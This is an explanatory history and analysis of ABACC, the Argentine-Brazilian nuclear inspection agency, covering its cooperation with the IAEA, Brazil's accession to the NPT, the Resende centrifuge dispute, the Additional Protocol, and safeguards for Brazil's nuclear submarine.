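During the wait, the IAEA could inspect only the imports that its older agreements covered. A 1994 IAEA article by ABACC staff traces those agreements to Brazil's deals with the United States and Germany, and to Argentina's with the United States, Germany, Canada and Switzerland. ABACC could inspect everything, and from its first inspections in the second half of 1992 until March 1994, a period of 15 to 20 months, it was the only international inspectorate with access to the two enrichment plants. If Argentina and Brazil had been hiding something together, no independent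 inspector would have been in a position to find it.

Once the agreement was in force, the IAEA suspended its older agreements with the two countries where no supplier was involved, and had to consult the suppliers about the rest. ABACC had until the end of April 1994 to send the IAEA a full list of nuclear material as of 31 March. It could manage this because it had been keeping accounts for a year and a half. The parties had also promised to make every effort to complete the detailed arrangements for individual plants within 180 days, by 31 August 1994. They were still negotiating terms for ten plants when Marzo gave his talk, by which time the inspection figures for all of 1995 were available.

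The IAEA could still inspect during the delay. Until a plant's arrangements were complete, inspectors could visit any location where the declarations showed nuclear material, not only the agreed measuring points. The yearly limits did not apply either, because they cover only routine inspections. The two governments therefore had more reason than the IAEA to finish the paperwork.

### The IAEA's doubts

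In a 2015 interview quoted in *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, Marzo said that IAEA inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could carry out technical verification at all, and that it took three years to convince them. He did not say when the three years began. If he was counting from the signing in 1991, the inspectors were convinced by the end of 1994, but in his talk a year or more later he still complained that coordination was "very weak" and that the IAEA's operations staff always resisted it. He may have been counting from March 1994, when the two bodies began to work together.

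His talk gives several examples. Each body put its own seal on the same container. The IAEA's inspectors brought their own multi-channel analysers from Vienna, which identify nuclear material by the energies of its gamma rays. They refused to use ABACC's because they wanted to be independent, but did so when their own broke. Sometimes five or six inspectors went to a very small laboratory that held only a few kilograms of material, perhaps natural uranium. Marzo thought this expensive and unnecessary. He was probably right about the laboratory, since a significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes.

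Marzo suspected that 25 difficult years with Euratom had made the IAEA cautious. That is plausible, but the IAEA had better reasons to doubt ABACC. ABACC was new, short of cameras, and dependent on inspectors paid by the two nuclear commissions. Both governments had built secret enrichment plants within the previous fifteen years. If they had been cheating together, they could have altered ABACC's instruments, and an IAEA inspector who borrowed one would have recorded false readings. Marzo proposed that the IAEA use ABACC's equipment but calibrate it against the IAEA's own standards. This would catch most faults and crude tampering, and would be cheaper than flying every instrument across the Atlantic.

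In February 1995 ABACC and the IAEA prepared a first draft of guidelines for working together. The IAEA later sent back a revised version, and when Marzo spoke they were about to discuss it in Vienna. He called the guidelines "water with sugar" because they required so little. They dealt mainly with common seals, including electronic ones, that both bodies could read, so that a container would need one seal instead of two. Seals are an easier place to start than cameras, because neither body has to trust the other's reading of a seal, whereas both need to be sure that nobody has altered a camera's pictures. The protocol does require them to agree in advance on the seals and cameras for each plant, and to use compatible methods.

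Working with the IAEA also greatly increased ABACC's workload. Its inspectors spent 106 days at plants in 1993, 562 in 1994 and 683 in 1995. Some of the increase came from the joint check of the initial inventory, but the total rose again in 1995, when little of that work remained. Marzo put ABACC's yearly budget at $3.5 million, excluding inspectors' salaries, while Redick had reported about $2 million. Marzo also said that the Brazilian commission's safeguards division had grown from six people to 12 or 14, and that Argentina's had grown similarly.

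The IAEA was also changing its methods. It asked to reuse samples from the initial inventory check for environmental analysis, which looks for traces of material that a plant has not declared. ABACC had no experience with this analysis, so it had to train inspectors and prepare laboratories with help from the US Department of Energy.

Countries that wanted assurance from someone other than Argentina and Brazil had to wait until the IAEA trusted ABACC's inspections, probably at least two years after those inspections began.

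### Joining Tlatelolco and the NPT

A country usually joins the NPT first and negotiates its safeguards afterwards. Argentina and Brazil negotiated safeguards first, and their inspections were already in place when they joined the two treaties they had previously rejected.

Argentina and Brazil turned first to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. They and Chile had proposed amendments to it, and the Quadripartite Agreement supplied the IAEA safeguards it required. By May 1994, two months after the agreement took effect, both countries had brought the treaty into force (ABACC 2004). Brazil did so by waiving the conditions that had kept the treaty from applying to it since the 1960s.

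The NPT was more difficult for Brazil. Argentina joined in 1995, after its foreign ministry concluded that staying out was depriving the country of access to nuclear technology. The two governments had always refused to join, and Brazil was now almost alone in staying out. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reports that President Fernando Henrique Cardoso sent the NPT to the Brazilian congress on 20 June 1997. If Brazil joined, only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan would remain outside.

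Many Brazilians had opposed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since the 1960s. In *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, a thesis completed in 1991, Wrobel (2017) argues that Brazil wanted no limits on its search for modern technology and came to treat the right to peaceful nuclear explosions as a symbol of independence. Critics also said the NPT froze the distribution of world power.

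By 1997 the first of these objections had lost most of its force. Brazil had renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in 1991 and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material in 1994, so joining the NPT would bring no new inspectors into its plants. The objection to unequal treatment remained, because joining would mean accepting that five other countries could keep their nuclear weapons, which Brazil's agreements with Argentina and the IAEA had not required.

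On 2 July 1998, the Brazilian congress approved the NPT on the understanding that Article VI requires effective measures to end the nuclear arms race and eliminate all atomic weapons. Sérgio Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat who had worked on the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, quotes the congress's decree in his preface to Wrobel and writes that this understanding has guided Brazilian policy ever since. But the passage he quotes contains no deadline and no threat to withdraw if the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Brazil could cite the understanding in later arguments, but it did not loosen any of Brazil's own obligations.

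Duarte also writes that Brazil signed the NPT in 1996, which is probably a slip. Countries have only been able to accede to the treaty, not sign it, since it came into force in 1970. Cardoso sent it to congress in 1997, and Brazil acceded in 1998.

Since the vote, critics within the Brazilian government have continued to argue that nothing good came of joining. They point out that restrictions on technology remained, that the nuclear powers set no timetable for disarmament, and that India and Israel enjoyed close relations with the United States while staying outside. The last point is a fair complaint about American policy but a weaker argument for Brazil staying out, because Brazil had already given up the freedom to build weapons that those two countries had used or kept.

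Brazil still had to show that its existing safeguards met the requirements of both Tlatelolco and the NPT. The Centre for International Law's *1999 Agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1999) contains the two letters confirming that the Quadripartite Agreement met them, so Brazil did not have to negotiate another agreement. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote on 31 May 1999, and Duarte, by then Brazil's representative in Vienna, accepted his terms on 30 July. The IAEA's board approved the exchange on 20 September.

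The letters also closed a gap in the original agreement, which was to last only while Argentina and Brazil remained parties to their own treaty. Either could leave on six months' notice, and comprehensive IAEA safeguards might then have lapsed along with ABACC's. Under the letters, IAEA safeguards remain legally binding on Brazil until it has left all three treaties.

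## Screened centrifuges and the refusal of the Additional Protocol, 2004–2011

By 1999 three treaties bound Brazil to accept IAEA inspection of all its uranium. In 2004 it refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 km from Rio de Janeiro. Brazil considered this consistent with its commitments because it believed inspectors could check the uranium without studying the machines.

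### The dispute at Resende

The navy designed the centrifuges and in 2000 agreed to build the plant for INB, the state company that makes Brazil's reactor fuel. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, a 2005 article by Squassoni and Fite, explains that the machines had two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil considered this a valuable commercial advantage.

Unannounced inspections made the secret harder to keep. At the navy's older plant at Iperó, the operator could delay inspectors for no more than two hours. Brazil reportedly feared that this would not be enough time to cover the sensitive parts at Resende, so it wanted to keep them covered all the time.

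Brazil reportedly denied the IAEA access to the plant twice in early 2004. In the better documented case, in April, Brazil barred visiting inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. The timing was bad, because the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had just admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and inspectors were investigating a programme that Iran had hidden for years. On 5 April the Brazilian foreign ministry protested in a note carried by Agência Brasil (2004) that nobody had ever doubted Brazil's compliance with its treaties.

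Some people doubted Brazil's explanation for the screens. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, by two American critics of the plant, argues that Brazil was probably hiding where the centrifuge design had come from. In December 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment company. Germany wanted to try him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the critics cite evidence that he had also helped Brazil. They may be right, but copied centrifuges can still make ordinary reactor fuel, so stolen blueprints would have embarrassed Brazil without showing that it wanted a bomb.

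ABACC settled how to inspect the Resende plant before the IAEA did. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004*, in April its Commission approved the recommendations of an advisory group it had set up on the subject, and in July the commissioners heard that these were now part of the inspection plan. The IAEA resumed talks with Brazil that year, using ABACC's approach as the basis. The Commission decides unanimously, so its two Argentine members had accepted a plan for inspecting Brazil's centrifuges about four months before the IAEA reached its own agreement.

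Odair Dias Gonçalves, one of the two Brazilian commissioners, also ran Brazil's nuclear commission and defended the restrictions in public. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) quotes him on the visit that ended the deadlock. Three IAEA experts accepted Brazil's restrictions on 18 October and toured the plant the next day to find out whether they could work under them. Gonçalves said they would be able to compare the plant with the design information Brazil had sent before building it.

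The experts saw the pipes and valves but not the other centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Inspectors returned on 16 November to confirm Brazil's account of the remaining steps before enrichment could begin. On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial secrets.

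Only some of the terms became public. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first of the plant's four modules but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for the others. Presumably the new casings would hide the bearings without a screen. The IAEA also got extra seals and cameras where uranium gas entered and left the cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges.

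Both sides had reasons to settle. Brazil needed an inspection plan before it could put uranium into the plant, and the IAEA could not apply its safeguards there until the uranium arrived. A Brazilian diplomat told the American embassy that the agreement was "routine and technical", according to a cable in Scoop's *Brazil and the IAEA*. Every new plant needs such an arrangement, but this one drew protests by Greenpeace, which few do. Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*).

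### Checking a plant by its cylinders

During the dispute, a Brazilian official quoted in the newspaper report *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* said that the IAEA was free to test the surroundings of the centrifuges and the uranium that went in and came out. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium, called the feed, into enriched product and depleted tails. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders of all three and measure the enrichment of their contents. If no uranium has gone missing, the feed weighs as much as the product and tails together and contains as much uranium-235.

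Suppose that a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235. It makes product at 4 per cent and leaves tails at 0.3 per cent. The two conditions allow only one answer for the weight of the product:

1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) ≈ 111 kg

The other 889 kg is tails. Of the 7.11 kg of uranium-235 in the feed, 4.44 kg is in the product and 2.67 kg is in the tails. If the inspectors find 889 kg of tails but only 100 kg of product, they can tell, without seeing the centrifuges, that about 11 kg of product is missing.

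The operator could try to make extra product by taking more uranium-235 out of the tails. If the tails are really at 0.25 per cent, the same feed yields about 123 kg of product, and the operator can declare 111 kg and keep 12 kg. But the tails would then weigh 12 kg less and contain less uranium-235 than the operator declared. Inspectors who weigh and measure the tails themselves have a good chance of noticing both.

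### What the balance misses

The balance cannot detect the enrichment of feed that the inspectors don't know about. Suppose the operator secretly brings in another 1,000 kg of natural uranium, enriches it, and takes away both the 111 kg of product and the 889 kg of tails. The declared cylinders still balance. About 17 tonnes of secret feed would yield 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched form, which is one significant quantity.

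Inspectors have three ways to catch this. They can watch the places where cylinders are connected, which is why the extra cameras and seals at Resende were important, and they can arrive without warning. They can also ask whether the plant is doing less declared work than it should be able to do. The work, in separative work units, is

product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)) and x is the share of uranium-235. For the declared 1,000 kg, this comes to

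111.1 × 2.924 + 888.9 × 5.771 − 1,000 × 4.869 ≈ 586

A hypothetical plant can do 60,000 units of enrichment work a year and declares 50 tonnes of feed. Enriching that feed takes about 29,000 units, less than half the plant's capacity. The other centrifuges may have been idle or enriching undeclared feed.

Screens can do real harm here, because inspectors estimate a plant's capacity from the number of centrifuges and how much work each can do, and the second figure depends on the design that Brazil was hiding. Inspectors could estimate that figure from the plant's output at full speed, but they would have to trust the operator that the plant was running at full speed. Squassoni and Fite wrote in 2005 that nobody outside Brazil knew how efficient the machines were. Brazil did face a practical obstacle to cheating in this way, because at the time it sent its mined uranium abroad to be turned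 into gas.

A second danger is that the operator enriches declared uranium to weapons grade between inspections. Roughly 750 kg of 4 per cent uranium would yield 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 per cent, enough for one bomb, if the leftover uranium was as rich in uranium-235 as natural uranium. The balance would show 750 kg missing from the store. But the imaginary plant could do the work required, about 1,400 units, in eight or nine days, so a yearly balance would come far too late and even a monthly one might.

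Swipe samples help with this. Inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of tiny uranium particles on it. A particle at 60 per cent is very hard to explain in a plant that makes reactor fuel. However, the laboratory needs time to find it, and swipes can't detect secret feed enriched to the usual 4 per cent, because those particles look like all the others. An unannounced inspector can notice new pipework between the cascades immediately. The IAEA's experts were therefore right to insist on seeing the pipes and valves, which are more useful than the bearings for detecting such changes.

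So the compromise was reasonable for Resende itself. It left a small weakness in estimating the plant's capacity, which cameras and surprise visits could partly cover. But no measurement at Resende could show whether Brazil had a second enrichment plant elsewhere.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA learned how serious that problem was in 1991, when it discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while under comprehensive safeguards. In 1997 its board responded by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. Most countries now have an Additional Protocol in force and a few dozen don't, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

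Under the Additional Protocol, a country gives the IAEA much more information about its nuclear activities, and the IAEA may ask to visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material and take environmental samples there (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, 2012). Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA could go to such places only through a special inspection, which is much harder to arrange.

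A workshop that makes centrifuges contains no uranium, so neither ABACC nor the IAEA has a routine right to enter it. Under the Additional Protocol, the country would have to declare the workshop and the IAEA could visit it. If the workshop had made 5,000 centrifuges and inspectors could find only 4,000 at the declared plants, they would have a reason to look for the rest. The protocol also requires information about uranium mines and mills, whose ordinary yellowcake does not appear in ABACC's accounts.

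The IAEA therefore concludes each year only that declared nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil has stayed in peaceful use. It draws the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, only for countries with the Additional Protocol.

Brazil has given several reasons for refusing the Additional Protocol. Jonas and colleagues list its complaints that the protocol puts new burdens on countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm, that it would cost money, and that the extra rules would hold back Brazil's nuclear industry. In May 2004 a Brazilian diplomat told a trade newsletter that Brazil did not need the protocol because it was an open democracy with a good record.

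The democratic argument is weak. Brazil had a civilian president from 1985, but its armed forces continued their secret nuclear work until Collor stopped it in 1990. In 2005 a former head of Brazil's nuclear commission claimed that the military had kept trying to build a bomb after Collor's order. The government vehemently denied this, and the claim may well be untrue, but inspectors who could visit only declared material were poorly placed to check it.

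Brazil's argument from the terms on which it joined the NPT is stronger. Squassoni and Fite write that it joined in 1998 on the assumption that it would not have to accept further safeguards. The protocol existed by then and was voluntary, so Brazil has no legal duty to sign it and broke no promise by declining. Jonas and colleagues answer that Brazil had already promised to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, and that without the protocol the IAEA can't confirm that it has done so. Both points are correct.

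Argentina has relied mainly on the argument, which it shares with Brazil, that inspecting each other gives the world more assurance than ordinary safeguards and that this should be enough. Neither country says that ABACC replaces the protocol.

### The export rule of 2011

The two governments soon had to defend that argument in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines had asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" in selling equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers sell it only to countries that already had working plants. The group argued for seven years about how to replace the vague wording, and many members wanted to require the Additional Protocol.

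Argentina and Brazil were members of the group, which decides by consensus, so either could block a rule that excluded them. South Africa also objected, although it had signed the protocol. A compromise draft offered an alternative to the protocol for countries in a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American research institute, explained that this wording was "shorthand" for ABACC. Pretorius (2013) mentions a report that one draft would have admitted only regional agreements made before a certain year, which would have stopped other countries from copying ABACC to avoid the protocol.

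In *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers* (May 2011), Goldschmidt warned the suppliers against compromising their principles. The suppliers adopted the rule the next month at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, and the White House welcomed it in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011).

Paragraph 6(c) requires the buyer to have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," to apply suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional system for accounting and control. The final wording has no cut-off year, so two other countries could in theory set up an agency like ABACC and claim the same treatment, if the IAEA's board approved it.

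Jonas and colleagues defend the rule but deny that it makes ABACC equal to the protocol. They read "pending this" as a hope that both countries will eventually sign. They think the suppliers accepted ABACC because it had a long record and both countries already had enrichment technology, and that the suppliers might trust a newer agency less. They also say that ABACC does not provide the assurance other countries expect, because it deals with undeclared activities only indirectly.

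Goorevich, one of the three, chaired a consultative body within the suppliers' group, so he knew the negotiations well and had an interest in defending the result. The article's account of why the suppliers accepted ABACC is probably too generous. ABACC's record made the exception easier to justify, but the exception was necessary because Argentina and Brazil could have blocked any tightening of the guidelines that left them out.

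The position has hardly changed since. In a statement to the NPT review conference on 5 May 2026, Brazil described Additional Protocols as "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and rejected any attempt to make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. It argued that inspections by ABACC and the IAEA already reinforce each other. On 12 May, Argentina asked the conference to add the word "voluntary" to a paragraph on the protocol and to remove "as soon as possible" from another that encouraged countries to adopt it. It also asked for a new paragraph on regional and bilateral inspection.

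Argentina looks slightly more likely to accept the Additional Protocol, because President Javier Milei's government has aligned itself closely with the United States. The two countries are replacing their nuclear cooperation agreement, which expires in October 2027. Infobae's *Argentina y Estados Unidos ratificaron su cooperación bilateral* (2026) reports that officials discussed safeguards and export controls in Washington in February. By August the technical work was complete and only the signing remained, according to NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026). Neither report mentions the protocol. American officials may have raised it privately, but Milei's diplomats were still asking for the word "voluntary" in May.

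### Would a neighbour look hard enough?

ABACC can make up for the lack of an Additional Protocol only if its inspectors are willing to find problems. Critics worry that two friendly countries might overlook each other's faults, or even hide a joint project. ABACC's defenders reply that inspectors stay thorough because each country fears the other might build a bomb.

That reply was most convincing when ABACC began. Argentine engineers had recently learned of secret plants in Brazil and had good reason to be curious. But fear of a bomb faded as relations improved, which was one of the purposes of the inspections. Some rivalry remained in 2005, when Argentine officials opposed plans to limit enrichment to countries that already did it. Squassoni and Fite suspect that Argentina did not want Brazil to overshadow it. Rivalry over prestige gives an inspector less reason to search a store carefully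 than fear of a bomb does.

The inspectors also have reasons to be lenient. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants, so an Argentine who writes a harsh report about a Brazilian plant could face one in return. Both governments now cite ABACC's good record when they refuse the protocol, so if ABACC found that Brazil had hidden uranium, Argentina would also lose its best argument for refusing. Argentina would still want to know about the uranium, but it might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

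Resende can support either side. The Argentine commissioners may have approved ABACC's plan early because their inspectors understood enrichment and knew they could check the plant without seeing the bearings. They may instead have done so as a favour to Brazil, or to protect secrets of their own at Pilcaniyeu. The IAEA later accepted a similar arrangement, which suggests that the Argentines were not careless. But the IAEA started from ABACC's plan, so its agreement is not entirely independent evidence.

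The IAEA is a good check on leniency at declared plants. It has made its own measurements since 1994 and has also found no diversion. If ABACC's inspectors had regularly ignored missing uranium, the IAEA would probably have noticed, except where both agencies took samples from the same containers.

Collusion is harder to rule out. Two governments that wanted to build a bomb together would do it at an undeclared site, where ABACC's inspectors would not go and the IAEA has no routine right to inspect. There is no good evidence that Argentina and Brazil have ever done this, but inspectors drawn from the two countries can't disprove the charge. The Additional Protocol would do more than anything else to address it.

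### What ABACC adds

ABACC made 103 inspections in 2004 and found no sign of diversion. It is not publicly known to have ever caught a diversion that the IAEA missed. There may have been nothing to catch, so this is little evidence of how good its inspectors are. But the claim that ABACC provides extra assurance has to rest on how it works rather than on past detections.

Much of ABACC's contribution is extra capacity. In the presentation *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, Peixoto (2010) lists equipment and costs shared with the IAEA, and unannounced inspections that the two agencies make together or separately. By 2024 ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It has also trained six of its own inspectors alongside six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende. This is useful,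 but the IAEA could buy the cameras and train the inspectors itself if its members gave it the money.

The IAEA would find it harder to replace ABACC's connections, which once got an operator to hand over withheld information within a week. ABACC also checks the two countries' reports before they go to the IAEA, so it can correct a clerical mistake before it becomes an international issue.

Argentina and Brazil gain the most from ABACC. The IAEA keeps the details of its inspections confidential, so if it were the only inspectorate, Argentina would learn little more than the IAEA's general conclusion about Brazil. Through ABACC, Argentine engineers inspect Brazilian plants, and Argentine commissioners hear of an unexplained shortage as soon as their Brazilian colleagues do. This gives Argentina a much earlier warning if uranium goes missing from a known plant, but it does little for a distant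 country worried about a secret one.

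## The agency now, and Brazil's nuclear submarine, 2012–2026

ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025. Its inspectors work at plants that stay in one place, so they can go back and measure the uranium again. But Brazil's navy is building a nuclear submarine that would take its uranium to sea for long periods. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA have been discussing how to keep track of that uranium since 2021.

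### What the figures show

ABACC publishes six figures for 2025, several of which are easy to misread: 75 facilities, 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material, 119 inspections, 98 inspectors, 45 surveillance cameras and 45 samples.

The 75 facilities are the ones that Argentina and Brazil have declared. There were also 75 at the end of 2024, when two-thirds were in Argentina and six were still under construction. Half were laboratories, stores and similar sites, and only five were enrichment plants.

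Ten tonnes of natural uranium and 8 kg of plutonium each count as one significant quantity, although the plutonium could be in a weapon much sooner. The total of 4,780 is therefore not a count of potential bombs. It rose by almost 3 per cent in a year, probably because the power stations keep making plutonium in their fuel.

The 98 inspectors are on a list that ABACC draws from, and all of them have other jobs. In 2024 ABACC called on 55 of the 100 then listed, for an average of 22 days each. The count of 45 cameras probably leaves out the IAEA's cameras at the same plants. The 45 samples are material that inspectors sent to a laboratory, which they do only when they need a very accurate result. In 2024 they took 49 of these samples and 56 swipe samples, but made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments.

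| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 108 | 112 | 119 |
| Checks of plant design | 70 | 59 | 61 | – |
| Inspector-days at plants | – | 340 | 543 | – |
| Inspector-days in total | 889 (probably) | about 870 | 1,222 | – |

The figures for 2020 come from Dunlap, and those for 2023 from ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), except for the total of about 870 days, which is calculated from the 40 per cent rise that ABACC reported for 2024. ABACC counts both the days its inspectors spend at plants and all the days they work for it, which presumably include travel and paperwork. Dunlap does not say which of these his figure of 889 inspector-days measures. It is close to the 2023 total and more than twice the days at plants that year, so it is probably a total. If so, ABACC did about as much work in 2023 as in 2020, despite the apparent fall.

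The number of inspections is a poor measure of how much inspecting ABACC does. In Brazil it made 59 inspections in 2023 and 60 in 2024, but the days its inspectors spent at Brazilian plants rose from 181 to 387. Most of the extra days were spent at the Angra 2 power station, which moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September 2024. ABACC kept inspectors there almost continuously to watch the fuel being loaded, because it can't easily be counted again once it is sealed in a container.

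Argentina also moved used fuel into dry storage that year, at Atucha I, but unattended instruments monitored the transfers there. The days inspectors spent at Argentine plants fell slightly, from 159 to 156.

In May 2022, Dunlap put ABACC's budget at about $5 million a year, with each country paying half. Marzo had put it at $3.5 million in the mid-1990s. American prices nearly doubled in between, so ABACC probably had about a quarter less to spend in real terms, although it had more plants to inspect.

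### A year's inspections

ABACC's planning officers draw up each year's verification plan. The 2024 plan included 48 full-inventory checks of plants. Operators know about these checks in advance because their staff have to take stock before inspectors can compare the result with the books.

A dishonest operator could use advance notice to put everything in order before inspectors arrive. ABACC therefore also makes random inspections at short notice at the plants that purify uranium and make fuel, and inspects other plants without notice. It made 17 unannounced inspections in 2024, 15 of them in Brazil, probably because of the centrifuges there.

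ABACC and the IAEA usually inspect together, and ABACC makes its own inspectors responsible for coordinating the visit. Both use the same auditing software, which ABACC developed, and share many of the cameras and instruments. In the mid-1990s, IAEA inspectors still brought their own analysers from Vienna. At four power stations, the equipment also sends its operating status to ABACC's headquarters, so a technician can repair a camera before a long gap in the recording forces inspectors to measure everything again.

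Some samples still cross the border for analysis in the other country's laboratories. Uranium hexafluoride used to be awkward to send because inspectors collected it as a gas. ABACC developed a method in which alumina pellets absorb the gas and hold the uranium as a solid. It published the method in the 2000s, but laboratories in several countries then had to show that it gave correct results, and ABACC did not use it in a routine inspection until 2024.

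ABACC trained 51 inspectors in 2024, mostly in groups of eight or nine. Inspectors may work for ABACC only three weeks a year, so they need reminding of procedures they seldom use.

Brazil has also changed which national body ABACC deals with. Its nuclear commission used to regulate nuclear plants while running some research centres. A separate regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Authority (ANSN), has now taken over regulation and the safeguards laboratory in Rio. This should make Brazil's reports to ABACC more credible, because the officials who check them no longer belong to an organisation that runs some of the sites. Argentina made the same separation in the 1990s. ANSN's head, Alessandro Facure, signed cooperation agreements with the American and Russian regulators in September 2026, according to Petronotícias' *ANSN assina acordos com EUA e Rússia para ampliar cooperação*.

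ANSN and the foreign ministry represented Brazil on 3 November 2026, when ABACC hosted the Liaison Committee in Rio. The committee reviews cooperation between ABACC and the IAEA. It is supposed to meet at least once a year, but this was only its 24th meeting since 1994, so the parties must have skipped several years. They have met more regularly recently.

### The clause on submarines

Brazil's navy has planned a nuclear submarine since 1979. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay under water far longer than a diesel one. Neither the treaty with Argentina nor the Quadripartite Agreement forbids such submarines. Article III of the treaty preserves each country's right to use nuclear energy to power vehicles, including submarines, and the two governments agreed to treat this use as peaceful.

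Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, a country that wants to use nuclear material for propulsion must tell the IAEA through ABACC. It must promise that the use breaks none of its other agreements and that the material will not go into weapons while the special procedures apply. The country and the IAEA then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when those procedures start and stop. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material. Ordinary inspection resumes as soon as the material goes to another nuclear use.

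The last part of the clause limits what the IAEA can ask for. The arrangement may cover timing, procedures and reporting, but it "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of such activity" or deal with how the navy uses the material.

The IAEA's standard agreement for NPT members has a similar clause, under which ordinary safeguards stop while the material is in a permitted military use. The Quadripartite Agreement replaces them with "special procedures". Brazil can therefore argue that its submarine fuel will never be outside safeguards, but the IAEA can reply that a procedure without any checking would be a weak safeguard. The Quadripartite Agreement does not describe the procedures, so its text supports both arguments.

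### What inspectors would lose sight of

Suppose a submarine's reactor holds 500 kg of uranium enriched to 19 per cent. This fuel contains 95 kg of uranium-235, or about 1.3 significant quantities. It might stay in the reactor for five years, and inspectors might not see it in that time. The IAEA expects a state to need at most one year to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon parts.

The inspectors could count the fuel elements when the fuel came back, but the material balance would be harder to close because the reactor would have used up some of the uranium-235. Producing a megawatt of heat for a day consumes about 1.2 grams. If the reactor could produce 50 megawatts of heat and averaged a quarter of full power for five years, it would use about 27 kg. At a third of full power, it would use about 37 kg. To tell which figure was right, the inspectors would need to know how hard the submarine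 had been running, which the navy would want to keep secret.

This gap of some 10 kg is much smaller than the significant quantity of 75 kg. The uranium is also inside fuel that has become dangerously radioactive, in a reactor that the navy would have to open in a dockyard. A government that wanted uranium for a bomb could take it much more easily before it reached the submarine.

The most important question is when the special procedures begin. If they begin once the fuel is in the reactor, ABACC and the IAEA can count finished fuel elements until then. If they begin at the fuel factory, because the fuel's design is secret, inspectors would also be unable to track powder and scrap, which are much easier to steal and harder to account for than finished elements. A factory that makes fuel for several submarines could have uranium under special procedures almost all the time.

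Brazil has told the IAEA that it will make the fuel in plants already under both agencies' safeguards. That is reassuring, but the IAEA has also had to suggest ways to protect secrets about the fuel, so ordinary inspection probably won't continue unchanged until the fuel is loaded.

Seals could cover part of the time at sea. If inspectors sealed the openings to the reactor before the submarine left and found the seals intact when it returned, they would have good evidence that nobody had removed the fuel, without needing to learn where the submarine had been. Brazil might object that inspectors on board would see too much, or that the clause limits the arrangement to timing and reporting.

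### Five years of talks

Brazil opened the talks with a letter of 10 December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023). According to the IAEA director general's next account, *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), Brazil proposed its own special procedures on 25 May 2022 and began discussing them with ABACC and the IAEA the next day. That autumn the IAEA visited the plants involved and responded with its own proposal. Four more meetings followed between May 2023 and November 2024.

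Most of the practical progress concerned a land-based prototype of the submarine's reactor, which the navy is building. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information, and inspectors tried out a way to check the building while protecting its secrets. Article 13 covers prototypes too, so this reactor will probably be the first test of the special procedures. It is an easier test than a submarine because a building doesn't move, and seals and cameras at the exits could show that the fuel was still inside.

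The IAEA also asked France about its part in the programme. France replied in October 2024 that it had been helping since 2008 with the conventional parts of the submarine.

There was still no arrangement in November 2025, when the IAEA's board discussed Brazil again. Japan acknowledged that the technical talks had accelerated and said it regards a comprehensive agreement with the Additional Protocol as the current standard (Shimizu 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Australia supported sending the finished arrangement to the board and opposed any parallel process that might bring in political influence (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). Australia is also acquiring nuclear-powered submarines, so it has its own reasons for wanting the IAEA's staff to settle the terms.

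The board's role could cause a dispute. The director general has promised to send it the arrangement for "appropriate action", but Article 13 rules out any approval of the activity itself. Brazil could say the board may only take note of the text, but members who dislike the terms will probably want a vote.

According to The Rio Times, diplomats in Vienna told the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* that Brazil would find it hard to get the procedures accepted without making concessions on the Additional Protocol. Article 13 does not make the protocol a condition. But the board's members know that Brazil needs their cooperation, and some may see this as their best chance to get Brazil to sign.

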